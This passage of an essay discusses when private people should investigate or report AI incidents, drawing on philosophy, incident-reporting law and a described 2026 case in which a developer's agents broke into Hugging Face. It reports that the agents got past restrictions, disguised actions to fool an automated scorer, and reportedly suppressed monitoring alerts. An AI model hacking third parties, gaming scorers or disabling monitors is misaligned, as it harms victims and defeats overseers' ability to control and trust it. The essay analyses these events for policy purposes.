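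In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander. The footage had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who helped only by speaking or by telephoning the police. The cameras covered busy city centres, and the rate might be different elsewhere.

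The two results are compatible. Philpot and colleagues studied whether the victim gets help from anyone, and they point out that they did not test whether an individual is less likely to help when others are present. On average, there were about 16 bystanders and just under four intervened, so most did nothing.

A suspected AI incident is usually more like the intercom experiment than the street footage, because people reading the same public page can't see one another and strange edits are much easier to misread than a punch. In the intercom experiment, which staged a seizure, 26 of 65 students ticked "I didn't know exactly what was happening" on a list of thoughts they might have had. Conditions became more like the street once Von Arx's group released its data, because investigators could then see what others were finding. Darley and Latané's results support reporting unless one knows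 that somebody else already has. The camera footage is a reason not to take drastic steps on the assumption that nobody else will act. Neither study measured whether the help did any good, so they are poor evidence for going beyond a report.

### Locke and Nozick on private judgement

Even when a private person ought to act, officials may be better placed to decide what happened and who should answer for it. John Locke gave the classic reason in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He expected that people living without a government, where everyone has the right to punish wrongs, would use that right badly. Self-love would lead them to favour themselves and their friends, anger would lead them to punish their enemies too harshly, and they would neglect wrongs done to others. They would therefore have good reason to set up a government with known laws, an impartial judge and the power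 to enforce judgements.

All of the investigators in 2026 had some stake in the answer. The invited reviewers worried about discouraging developers from future reviews, which is close to the partiality towards friends that Locke described, and anyone who has spent weeks on a discovery would like it to be important. Officials can be partial too. Locke pointed out that absolute monarchs are only men, and a government department that depends on a company's models isn't obviously a neutral judge of that company.

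Locke's argument is about judging and punishing, so it gives a victim no reason to stop reading its own logs, which hold evidence an impartial judge would need. He also allowed people to defend themselves in emergencies, when the law could not act in time to protect them.

Robert Nozick took up the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a private protection agency that serves nearly everyone in an area, alongside a few independent people who insist on enforcing justice for themselves. Nozick argued that the agency may stop them if their way of deciding who is guilty is unreliable or unfair, or if nobody has shown it to be reliable. He relied on the principle that if punishing someone would be wrong unless they were guilty, nobody may punish them without first establishing guilt by about the best means available, even if they are in fact guilty.

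In the German wiki case, if Von Arx's group had accused OpenAI based only on the agents' names, the accusation would have been reckless, even though it was true. The visitor log made the accusation much more defensible, and the group let other people test its method by releasing its data.

Nozick argued that the agency must compensate people it leaves worse off by forbidding them to enforce their own rights, most simply by protecting them itself. Officials who tell a victim not to follow an intruder and then leave the report unread have restricted the victim without compensation. That seems a good reason for the victim to complain loudly and perhaps to take the evidence elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to break into a third party's server, since the third party had no part in the restriction or the failure to compensate.

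His principle also applies to officials. An agency that attributes attacks carelessly has no better claim to accuse or punish than a careful volunteer, although it will usually have more power to do so.

### Raz's test, and what follows when officials fail it

Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is probably the most useful for deciding when to defer. Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate for someone who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out alone. The researcher in the gardening club example already has reasons to preserve evidence, protect the club and avoid warning a possible culprit. If a police cybercrime unit that knows of forty similar cases says to leave the site alone, the researcher will probably serve those reasons better by obeying. In Raz's view, the instruction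 then replaces the researcher's own weighing of the matter, because treating it as just one more consideration would lose the benefit of having an authority.

An official body can pass this test without knowing more than the people it instructs. If twenty researchers each visit a small website and write to its owner, they will muddle the visitor log and exhaust the owner, so somebody has to decide who does what. Almost any competent coordinator can fill that role if people follow its instructions.

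Officials who lack expertise in one subject can still have authority on others. Raz's example was an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety even though most other people are. Similarly, a researcher who has read thousands of agent transcripts has little reason to accept a general detective's opinion on whether an AI agent wrote a particular post. The detective may still know far better how to keep evidence usable in court and when to approach a suspect. If so, the researcher should defer on those matters and explain the technical ones to the detective.

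Many people may wrongly believe they are in the pharmacologist's position. Raz's test depends on how well a person would actually do, which may have little to do with their confidence. Hugging Face had capable staff and could examine its own servers, but it was still wrong when it suggested what kind of model had attacked it. Someone whose attributions have never been checked should probably expect to do worse.

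Raz also distinguished a clear mistake from a large one. If a long column of whole numbers contains a single fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without redoing the sum. An error of thousands may be impossible to spot without starting again. Raz left open whether a clear mistake cancels an authority's directive. But the distinction is useful to an outsider who holds a saved page dated a month before an official account says the activity began, because they can point out the error without claiming to be able to run the whole inquiry.

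Sometimes no official body exists, or one exists on paper but never issues instructions. How often this happens depends on the powers and staffing of real agencies, which vary widely. When it does happen, the researcher has nothing to obey, and Raz's argument gives no reason to wait. But the researcher may still be biased, duplicate someone else's work or do damage by accident, which are problems an authority could have helped with. The sensible response is to get some of the same benefits by other means, such as asking someone with no stake in the outcome to check the evidence and telling others who are investigating the same incident.

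General laws still apply when no specialist AI body exists. A law against entering other people's systems is a directive in Raz's sense, and it passes his test for most people in most cases, because people who feel sure they have a good reason to break in are often wrong.

The lack of an official body seems to expand what a private person may do more than what they must do. Rulli and Millum discuss malaria researchers in Mali who find that a participant has a severe heart defect that no local hospital can treat. Flying the patient abroad could be praiseworthy but more than the researchers owe. They could still press for a health system that treats such patients. Similarly, a volunteer who finds that no agency accepts reports about stray AI agents isn't obliged to spend a year doing that work, but does have a reason to say publicly that such an agency is needed.

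Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, has objected that passing Raz's test can't be enough to establish authority. I may do better by following an expert's advice, but that alone doesn't give the expert a right to command me. If it did, skilled private groups could claim authority over everyone less skilled. METR may understand a company's agents better than any police force does, and a developer may be foolish to ignore METR's advice, but the developer isn't disobeying anyone by doing so.

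### Looking, accusing, punishing and coercing

Critics sometimes call uninvited investigators vigilantes. In *What Is Vigilantism?* (1996), the criminologist Les Johnston used the word for private citizens who plan together and voluntarily use or threaten force against real or supposed wrongdoers, to make themselves or others secure. Someone who reads a public visitor log and reports it does none of this. But people can also be hurt without force. Daniel Trottier's *Digital Vigilantism as Weaponisation of Visibility* (2017) describes people who take offence at someone's conduct and coordinate retaliation online, often by exposing the person as punishment.

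Finding facts is the easiest of these activities to defend. If it stays within public material, it does little harm to others, except sometimes to their privacy, and it gathers the evidence an impartial judge would need. Accusing someone is harder to defend because it changes how others treat that person before anyone has tested the evidence. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users studied public photographs and wrongly named a missing student as a suspect. Studying the photographs did little harm, but naming him hurt his family, who were already searching for him.

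Simon, Powers and Gunnemann seem to have had a similar view of publicity. Peat reports that they ranked twelve shareholder tactics by aggressiveness and put public statements at the top, above lawsuits. He found this odd at first but then decided it might well be correct. An outsider who would never sue a company may post an accusation in a minute, without any of the checks a court would impose.

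An outsider should also want much stronger evidence before publicly naming an individual than before naming a company. If a company's AI agents have been using other people's websites, naming the company lets the sites' owners know whom to ask, and the company has the means to reply. Naming the engineer who was on duty does little except punish the engineer, who may be unable to answer without breaking a contract. Even when the evidence is strong, it is usually better to give an individual's name to an authority in private.

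The duty of rescue does not justify private punishment, such as wiping a company's files in revenge or harassing its staff, because punishment comes after the harm. Defenders of vigilantes sometimes argue that when the state fails to protect people, those people regain the right to punish that they gave up. Locke's theory allows for this. But people using that right would again be prone to the bias and bad temper that made it dangerous, and one ignored report about an AI agent falls far short of the collapse of the state.

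Coercion is harder to rule out, because it can prevent harm. Locking a stranger out of their own server might stop an attack that is running from it, and whether that is ever acceptable is a question for the ethics and law of emergencies. Threatening to publish embarrassing records unless a company stops training a model is much more doubtful, because the person making the threat takes over a decision that affects many people who cannot hold that person to account. Blocking an agent from one's own server is different, because it coerces nobody who had a right to be there.

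### A duty to report and a duty to investigate

A stranger's duty of easy rescue is nearly always a duty to report. Darley and Latané distinguished "direct" intervention, like swimming out to someone who is drowning, from "reportorial" intervention, which means telling someone who is qualified to help. Direct intervention often takes skill or strength and may be dangerous, while almost anyone can report. According to Friedland, French and Quebec law let a bystander satisfy the legal duty to help by calling for aid.

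Investigating an incident is seldom easy. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the invited reviewers needed several visits and a lot of computing. An investigation also has no natural end, whereas someone who reports an incident has done most of their duty once somebody able to act confirms receiving the report. They do need to check enough to describe accurately what they saw. The duty to report is strongest when the victim doesn't know about the incident, as with two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered.

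Causing the problem changes both duties. Simon and his co-authors held that even a company with no general duty to do good must avoid and correct the injuries it causes, which they called the "moral minimum". A developer whose agents have broken into a server must therefore tell the owner without waiting to be asked, and it must also investigate, because nobody else has the transcripts. Locke argued that people are biased judges in their own cases, so the developer should also let somebody else check its investigation. A customer who gave an agent careless instructions has the same duty on a smaller scale, starting with a check of their own records.

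A person's role can give them a duty to investigate that a stranger doesn't have. Rulli and Millum trace the stronger duties of doctors and firefighters to the history of each profession, an implicit contract with society and the individual's choice to join. These duties cover little beyond the profession's own work. A lifeguard has a stronger duty than other people to help a struggling swimmer, but no stronger duty to help someone in a burning building. Similarly, a website's security officer has a duty to look into strange logins on that site but not on others. The role of a developer's employee is more conflicted.

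What AI safety researchers owe as a profession is less clear. Rulli and Millum regard even the medical researcher's role as unsettled, and AI safety is a far younger field. Some people in it have publicly taken on the job of watching for dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and it seems reasonable to expect more from them than from researchers who study something else. I am wary of stretching this into a duty to examine every suspicious website.

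Skill has a smaller effect on the duty to act. Friedland argues that a company's duty to assist is stronger the more uniquely it is positioned to help without undue risk, and something similar is plausible for individuals. A person who can recognise an AI agent's traffic in ten minutes can easily write a report that would take someone else a week. They also owe the owner a better report, one that explains why the posts are probably not ordinary spam and why it might be worth saving a copy before deleting them. Skill creates a duty to investigate only if the danger is serious, few others could do the work, and the person can do it without entering anybody's system. The volunteers who traced agents through public wikis in September 2026 may have met the last two conditions, but it was hard to know whether the danger was serious until they had looked.

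## Which authorities can investigate, and how quickly

It is less obvious where to report a suspected AI incident than where to report a plane crash. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. This seems right, at least for the United States, though several agencies had a mandate to investigate some part of the attack, such as the crime, the loss of data or OpenAI's promises to its customers.

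### Finding a body that can act

An agency can act on a report if it has jurisdiction over the company or the victim, some law covers that kind of harm, and it can make people hand over evidence. The developer holds the transcripts, so an agency that can only ask for them may learn no more than a journalist would. Expertise also matters, but an agency can hire or borrow experts.

| Body | Who can report to it | What it can make a company do | Main limit |
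|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers, who must; the public, who may | Very little; the state attorney general enforces the law | Only "critical safety incidents" |
| A state attorney general | Anyone | Answer a subpoena; obey a court order if the state sues and wins | Needs a likely breach of consumer, privacy or similar law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Produce documents and testimony | Consumer protection; does not settle individual complaints |
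| Police, including the FBI | Anyone, especially victims | Give up evidence under a warrant | Needs a suspected crime |
| A national cybersecurity agency | Anyone | Usually little; it helps victims and warns others | Depends mostly on cooperation |
| A European data-protection authority | People whose data is affected; organisations that lose data | Open its records, stop using data, pay fines | Only personal data |
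| The European AI Office | Developers of the most capable models, who must | Supply information, let experts test a model, withdraw it from sale, pay fines | Mainly models on the EU market |

It is usually sensible to report to more than one body and to tell each about the others. Some state laws restrict what agencies may share.

### What the state AI laws make reportable

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train their models. They must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*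 that companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine for a first violation will be $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

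The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.
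- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This threshold is very high. An incident in which an agent wiped a small company's only database would not meet it unless somebody got hurt or the agent had also deceived its developer in the way described.

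SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which both developers and the public can report incidents. A report should include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so a member of the public has a reason to say which of the four kinds of event they think they have seen. That will often be hard, because an outsider without the transcripts can rarely show that a model deceived its developer.

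Outsiders also can't easily check whether a developer has already reported an incident. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymized.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face under any of the three laws. Only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for a required report was deception. SB 53 sets several conditions for deception, and all of them must be met.

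The agents had to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had got past restrictions and used stolen information, which looks deceptive. But Arnold and Llerena thought the agents could also be described as using every available means to complete their tasks. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

The August review by METR and Redwood Research partly answered this by finding that some agents had disguised their actions in the record. Arnold and Llerena then wrote that the goal "wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it". In the review, every agent that gave a reason was trying to fool the automated scorer, so it doesn't support Common Dreams' further claim that the agents were hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. OpenAI could argue that a scorer only grades work and is neither a control nor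 a form of monitoring. A regulator could reply that developers rely on test scores to judge how dangerous a model is, so a model that fakes them undermines oversight. The regulator's argument seems slightly better, but a court might disagree.

A later disclosure, separate from the July attack, fits the wording more closely and is much nearer to what the lawmakers seem to have had in mind. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's claim that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

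The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software weaknesses in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The impossible tasks that pushed agents towards cheating were also accidental, which strengthens the argument.

Finally, the deception had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to meet, since an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of a mass disaster. Their view may be too generous to OpenAI, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. The agents had done both, and fell short of the definition only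 in the scale of the harm. Greater harm is also easier to imagine because hundreds of them took part. Still, the law gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, and the concealment was mostly minor and easy to spot.

The case for a duty to report was therefore clearly stronger in September than in July, though still open to dispute. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised OpenAI to file a report, since it needs little more than a date and a summary. Arnold and Llerena also seem right to complain more generally that often nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or a greater risk without the information a report is supposed to provide. They would prefer developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. The July attack would have met all three criteria within a day of OpenAI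 recognising the agents as its own.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could make it harder for smaller companies to compete with large ones, but that the protections might be necessary.

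### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for finished products. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The breach of a private company's servers fits these categories much more easily than it fits California's.

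The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face published its account. The AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As written, these powers suit a technical investigation better than anything in the American state laws.

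But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. The rest ran on a released model, and it is debatable whether OpenAI's duties for that model were enough to bring the whole incident under the Act.

Under the Act, providers of "high-risk" products, such as some AI used in hiring or medicine, must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. The deadline is generally 15 days, but 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most high-risk duties past their original start date of August 2026, so anyone relying on them should check whether that date has changed. Members of the public may complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. They have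 no formal right to complain to the AI Office, but they can still write to it.

### Police, cybersecurity agencies and data-protection authorities

Most incidents will fall outside the AI laws, but a break-in is still a crime, and anyone can report one to the police. In the United States, the FBI takes reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. With a judge's approval, police can search premises and seize records. They can also require a company that hosts accounts or data to preserve what it has for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a warrant or other order. This may be their most valuable early step, so a victim who knows that a hosting company will soon delete its logs should say so at the top of the report.

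Police are less well suited to deciding what an AI developer did wrong. Hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July. Little has become public about any criminal investigation that followed, but investigators rarely discuss open cases.

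National cybersecurity agencies, such as CISA in the United States, help victims recover, and they warn others who have the same weakness. They have no general power to make an AI company show them its transcripts. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on September 10 Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. His request suggests that the agencies could not simply demand that information.

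In the EU, an organisation that loses control of personal data must normally tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority can order the organisation to produce information, inspect its premises and stop it from using the data. People whose data is involved can also complain to the authority, and if it does not update them within three months, they can go to court. Individuals get such definite rights through few other official channels. But the authority will investigate how personal data was handled, which may have little to do with why an agent misbehaved.

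### The official response to the Hugging Face attack

The table counts days from July 16, when Hugging Face published its first account.

| Day | Date | Official step | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | August 3 | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records and stop the tests | Alabama followed with a subpoena |
| 39 | August 24 | Alabama opens an investigation and issues a subpoena | Still waiting for some of the material on day 64 |
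| 52 at the latest | September 6 | California's investigation becomes public | Led to a subpoena and then a lawsuit |
| 56 | September 10 | Senators Hawley and Van Hollen write to OpenAI | Hawley set a deadline of day 77 for answers |
| 76 | September 30 | The FTC confirms an investigation of several AI companies | Led to formal demands |
| 77 | October 1 | California announces a subpoena | The state considers OpenAI's answers inadequate |
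| 90 | October 14 | The FTC sends formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned to question executives next |
| 123 | November 16 | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI objects to being singled out |

On December 5, day 142, the lawsuit was less than three weeks old. None of these bodies appears to have published its own findings about what happened.

The August 3 letter was quick and took few resources. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep all relevant records, protect employees who report harm, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). The records included any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself", according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). The attorneys general could not enforce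 the whole letter by themselves, but a company that deletes records after such a notice takes a serious legal risk. For a private person worried about evidence disappearing, sending such a notice is probably the most useful thing an attorney general can do in the first month.

The Pennsylvania announcement also says, incorrectly, that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The model was unreleased, which is central to the legal argument about what OpenAI had to report. Lawyers in a consumer-protection office can't be expected to know every such detail, so a technically skilled reporter has good reason to explain the basics in plain words.

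Alabama was the first to announce a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026) names both the company and its chief executive. The state was looking for violations of its deceptive trade practices law, according to *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (Novaknown, 2026). More than three weeks later, the state complained that OpenAI had not turned over everything the state wanted, as *Katherine Robertson* (Knowles, 2026) reported. Subpoenas evidently often lead to disputes over documents.

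*OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry in response to OpenAI's own published investigation. He called the company's handling of the test reckless, objected that it had redacted important details, and sent 16 questions. OpenAI's report and the review by METR and Redwood Research both came out on day 41, before the FTC or California announced any demand for documents. In this case, officials were largely following up on what private investigators had already made public.

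The FTC probably moved faster than its confirmation on day 76 suggests. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the inquiry had been under way for months. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) then broke the news of the formal demands. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations, so an outside group that has investigated an incident could have to hand over its notes.

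California had an unusual advantage because OpenAI had made binding security commitments in 2025 in return for the state's approval of its restructuring, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said that his office had been engaged with the incident from the start. Even so, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates the start of the formal investigation to September, and the subpoena came a few weeks later.

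The lawsuit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from practices the state considers unsafe. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, official pressure revealed an important fact that no outsider had found. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the related accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations.

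These are one side's allegations. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that every major AI lab faces the same challenge. The court may take years to decide who is right. The legal questions are mostly about what OpenAI promised and whether its conduct endangered the public. Investigating why the agents behaved as they did would mean asking different questions, probably with different staff.

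### A proposal for an AI investigation board

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It would have staff able to examine AI systems, and it could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, an investigation could begin only after a clear trigger and would have to stick to the incident. The law would also protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several technical investigations at once.

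The NTSB is a good model in that it looks for causes without assigning legal blame, and the law keeps its conclusions about an accident out of civil suits for damages. People may therefore speak to it more freely than they would to an attorney general preparing a case. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, but the full investigation often takes a year or more.

Deciding which incidents should trigger an investigation would be difficult. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for relying on disputed ideas such as deception and loss of control, but a board would also need a threshold. Counting any loss of control might have produced more than 80 cases from OpenAI alone, while counting only deaths would have excluded the Hugging Face attack. A sensible compromise might be to let the board choose which reported incidents to investigate, since a small team could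 learn more by studying a few carefully than by rushing through all of them.

The evidence is also easier to destroy than an aircraft's wreckage, because it sits on the developer's own computers, where a routine deletion could erase it before an investigator arrived. The board would need a rule that automatically requires developers to preserve records once they discover an incident. It would also need people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate or depend on those companies for access.

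The United States tried something similar for cybersecurity in 2022, when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts. In a 2024 report, the board concluded that an intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable. But it could not compel evidence, several of its members worked in the industry, and in January 2025 the government dismissed them all while they were examining another major attack. An AI board without its own legal powers and secure appointments could easily run into the same problems.

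At present, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet. A board that could investigate both would reduce the advantage of staying quiet, even though compulsory investigations might make developers less willing to invite reviewers in.

By early December 2026, Congress did not seem to have made much progress toward an investigation board. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, a much larger project. Common Dreams describes another bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, as mainly concerned with limiting regulation. The Trump administration's agreement with leading developers includes independent auditing, but Duball notes that the agreement is not binding.

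### What to expect after a report

A private person who reports an incident to the authorities can expect at most an acknowledgement within a day, often an automatic one. The exception is an immediate danger to life, which the emergency services handle. For anything else, the affected organisation and the developer are much more likely than an official to act on the first day.

A good result within a month would be a case number, a named contact, and perhaps a request to preserve evidence. The Hugging Face attack drew worldwide attention and involved one of the world's best-known companies, yet the first announced official step, a letter, took 18 days. A small group reporting a minor incident, such as a gardening club that has noticed strange posts, should expect less. Reporting to the developer at the same time can speed things up, because SB 53's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers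 an incident. A clear, dated message also makes it harder for the company to say later that it didn't know.

A serious, well-documented incident may lead to subpoenas or a lawsuit within a year. The person who reported it may learn of them only from the news, and may never get an explanation of what the AI system did. Officials may also come back with questions months later, so that person should keep the original files even if the first reply was a form letter.

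## Why well-meaning people act too often when each decides alone

A person whose report got only a form letter in reply may decide to act alone, and so may anyone else who noticed the same incident. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that people in this position will take harmful steps too often, even if none of them is selfish or careless. This happens when several people can take a step, each judges its value with some error, and the step goes ahead if even one of them decides in favour.

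One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Plenty of other people could have brought in rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once Austin misjudged the risk.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

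Suppose five researchers independently learn how some AI agents got into a company's servers, and the company has not yet fixed the weakness. Publishing the details now would do more harm than good, so say its true value is −1. Each researcher estimates that value with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero.

A single researcher publishes wrongly only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. Each of the five therefore holds back with probability 0.84, and all five do so with probability 0.84^5, or 0.42. The probability that at least one publishes is 0.58, and with ten researchers it rises to 0.82. In general, if *V* is the true value and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The same formula applied to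 the seizure experiment, but there the victim needed somebody to act.

| People able to act | Chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 | Threshold that holds this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.8 |

The last column gives the estimate each person should require before acting. To hold the group's error to 5%, each of five people can be wrong only about 1% of the time, because 0.99^5 is about 0.95. A normal error exceeds 2.3 about 1% of the time, so if the true value is −1, the required estimate is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3.

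If publishing were really worth +1, five researchers who all used this stricter threshold would still publish about 90% of the time, since only one of them has to estimate a value above it. But a researcher who used it and was actually the only finder would publish just 37% of the time, so it helps a good deal to know roughly how many others there are.

None of the five researchers is biased, and the average of their estimates would be a good guide, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. If their errors are normally distributed, the largest of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations, and the largest of ten about 1.5. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

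Good individual judgement gives little protection in a large group. If each of 100 scientists has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous project, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a real case of this.

### When any one person can say no

The same arithmetic makes groups act too rarely when any one member can block a step. Suppose a warning to customers is worth +1 and a company sends it only if five departments approve. Each department wrongly objects 16% of the time, so 58% of the time at least one objects and the warning isn't sent, even though nobody at the company wants to hide anything.

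Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the same curse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore a poor way to prevent rash action, because it replaces one error with an equally large one in the other direction. A majority vote does much better. The five would approve a step worth −1 only about 3% of the time, and would reject a step worth +1 equally rarely.

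If the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, a group might reasonably require four votes out of five. That would cut the chance of approving the harmful step to about 0.3%, but the group would reject the good step 18% of the time. Outsiders investigating an incident together would do well to agree on a rule like this before they find anything, because a member who already wants to publish will probably prefer a looser one.

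### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act or block alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough that the group as a whole is no longer biased toward acting or blocking. They describe three ways to do this, which suit different circumstances.

The simplest remedy is to talk. If the five researchers shared their evidence and acted on the average of their estimates, they would publish wrongly only about 1% of the time. But they need time and a way to find one another, and they have to be able to talk without spreading the details they are worried about. Someone who has found a serious weakness can't post it on a public forum to ask whether to publish it, though they can usually ask the developer to put them in touch with other finders. People may also still disagree after they have all seen the same evidence.

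Someone who can't reach the others can still correct their own threshold by judging how good the step would look if everyone else had decided against it, since only then does their own decision settle the matter. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four when good and bad steps are equally common and the errors are about as large as the differences in true value. These figures are lower than those in the table because they balance harmful steps against missed opportunities, instead of capping one kind of error. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, added that if identical people who share a goal all follow the best common rule, none can do better by departing from it alone.

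*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends this reasoning, using work on juries by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Suppose each of five people gets a favourable or unfavourable impression of the step, and each impression is right 75% of the time. If a person with a favourable impression supposes that the other four have unfavourable ones, they should put the chance that the step is good at only 1 in 28. So a fully rational person will stay silent if everyone else is simply following their own impression. But the others can reason the same way. If they would all stay silent whatever their impressions, their silence is no evidence about the step, and the person can again use their own impression as evidence.

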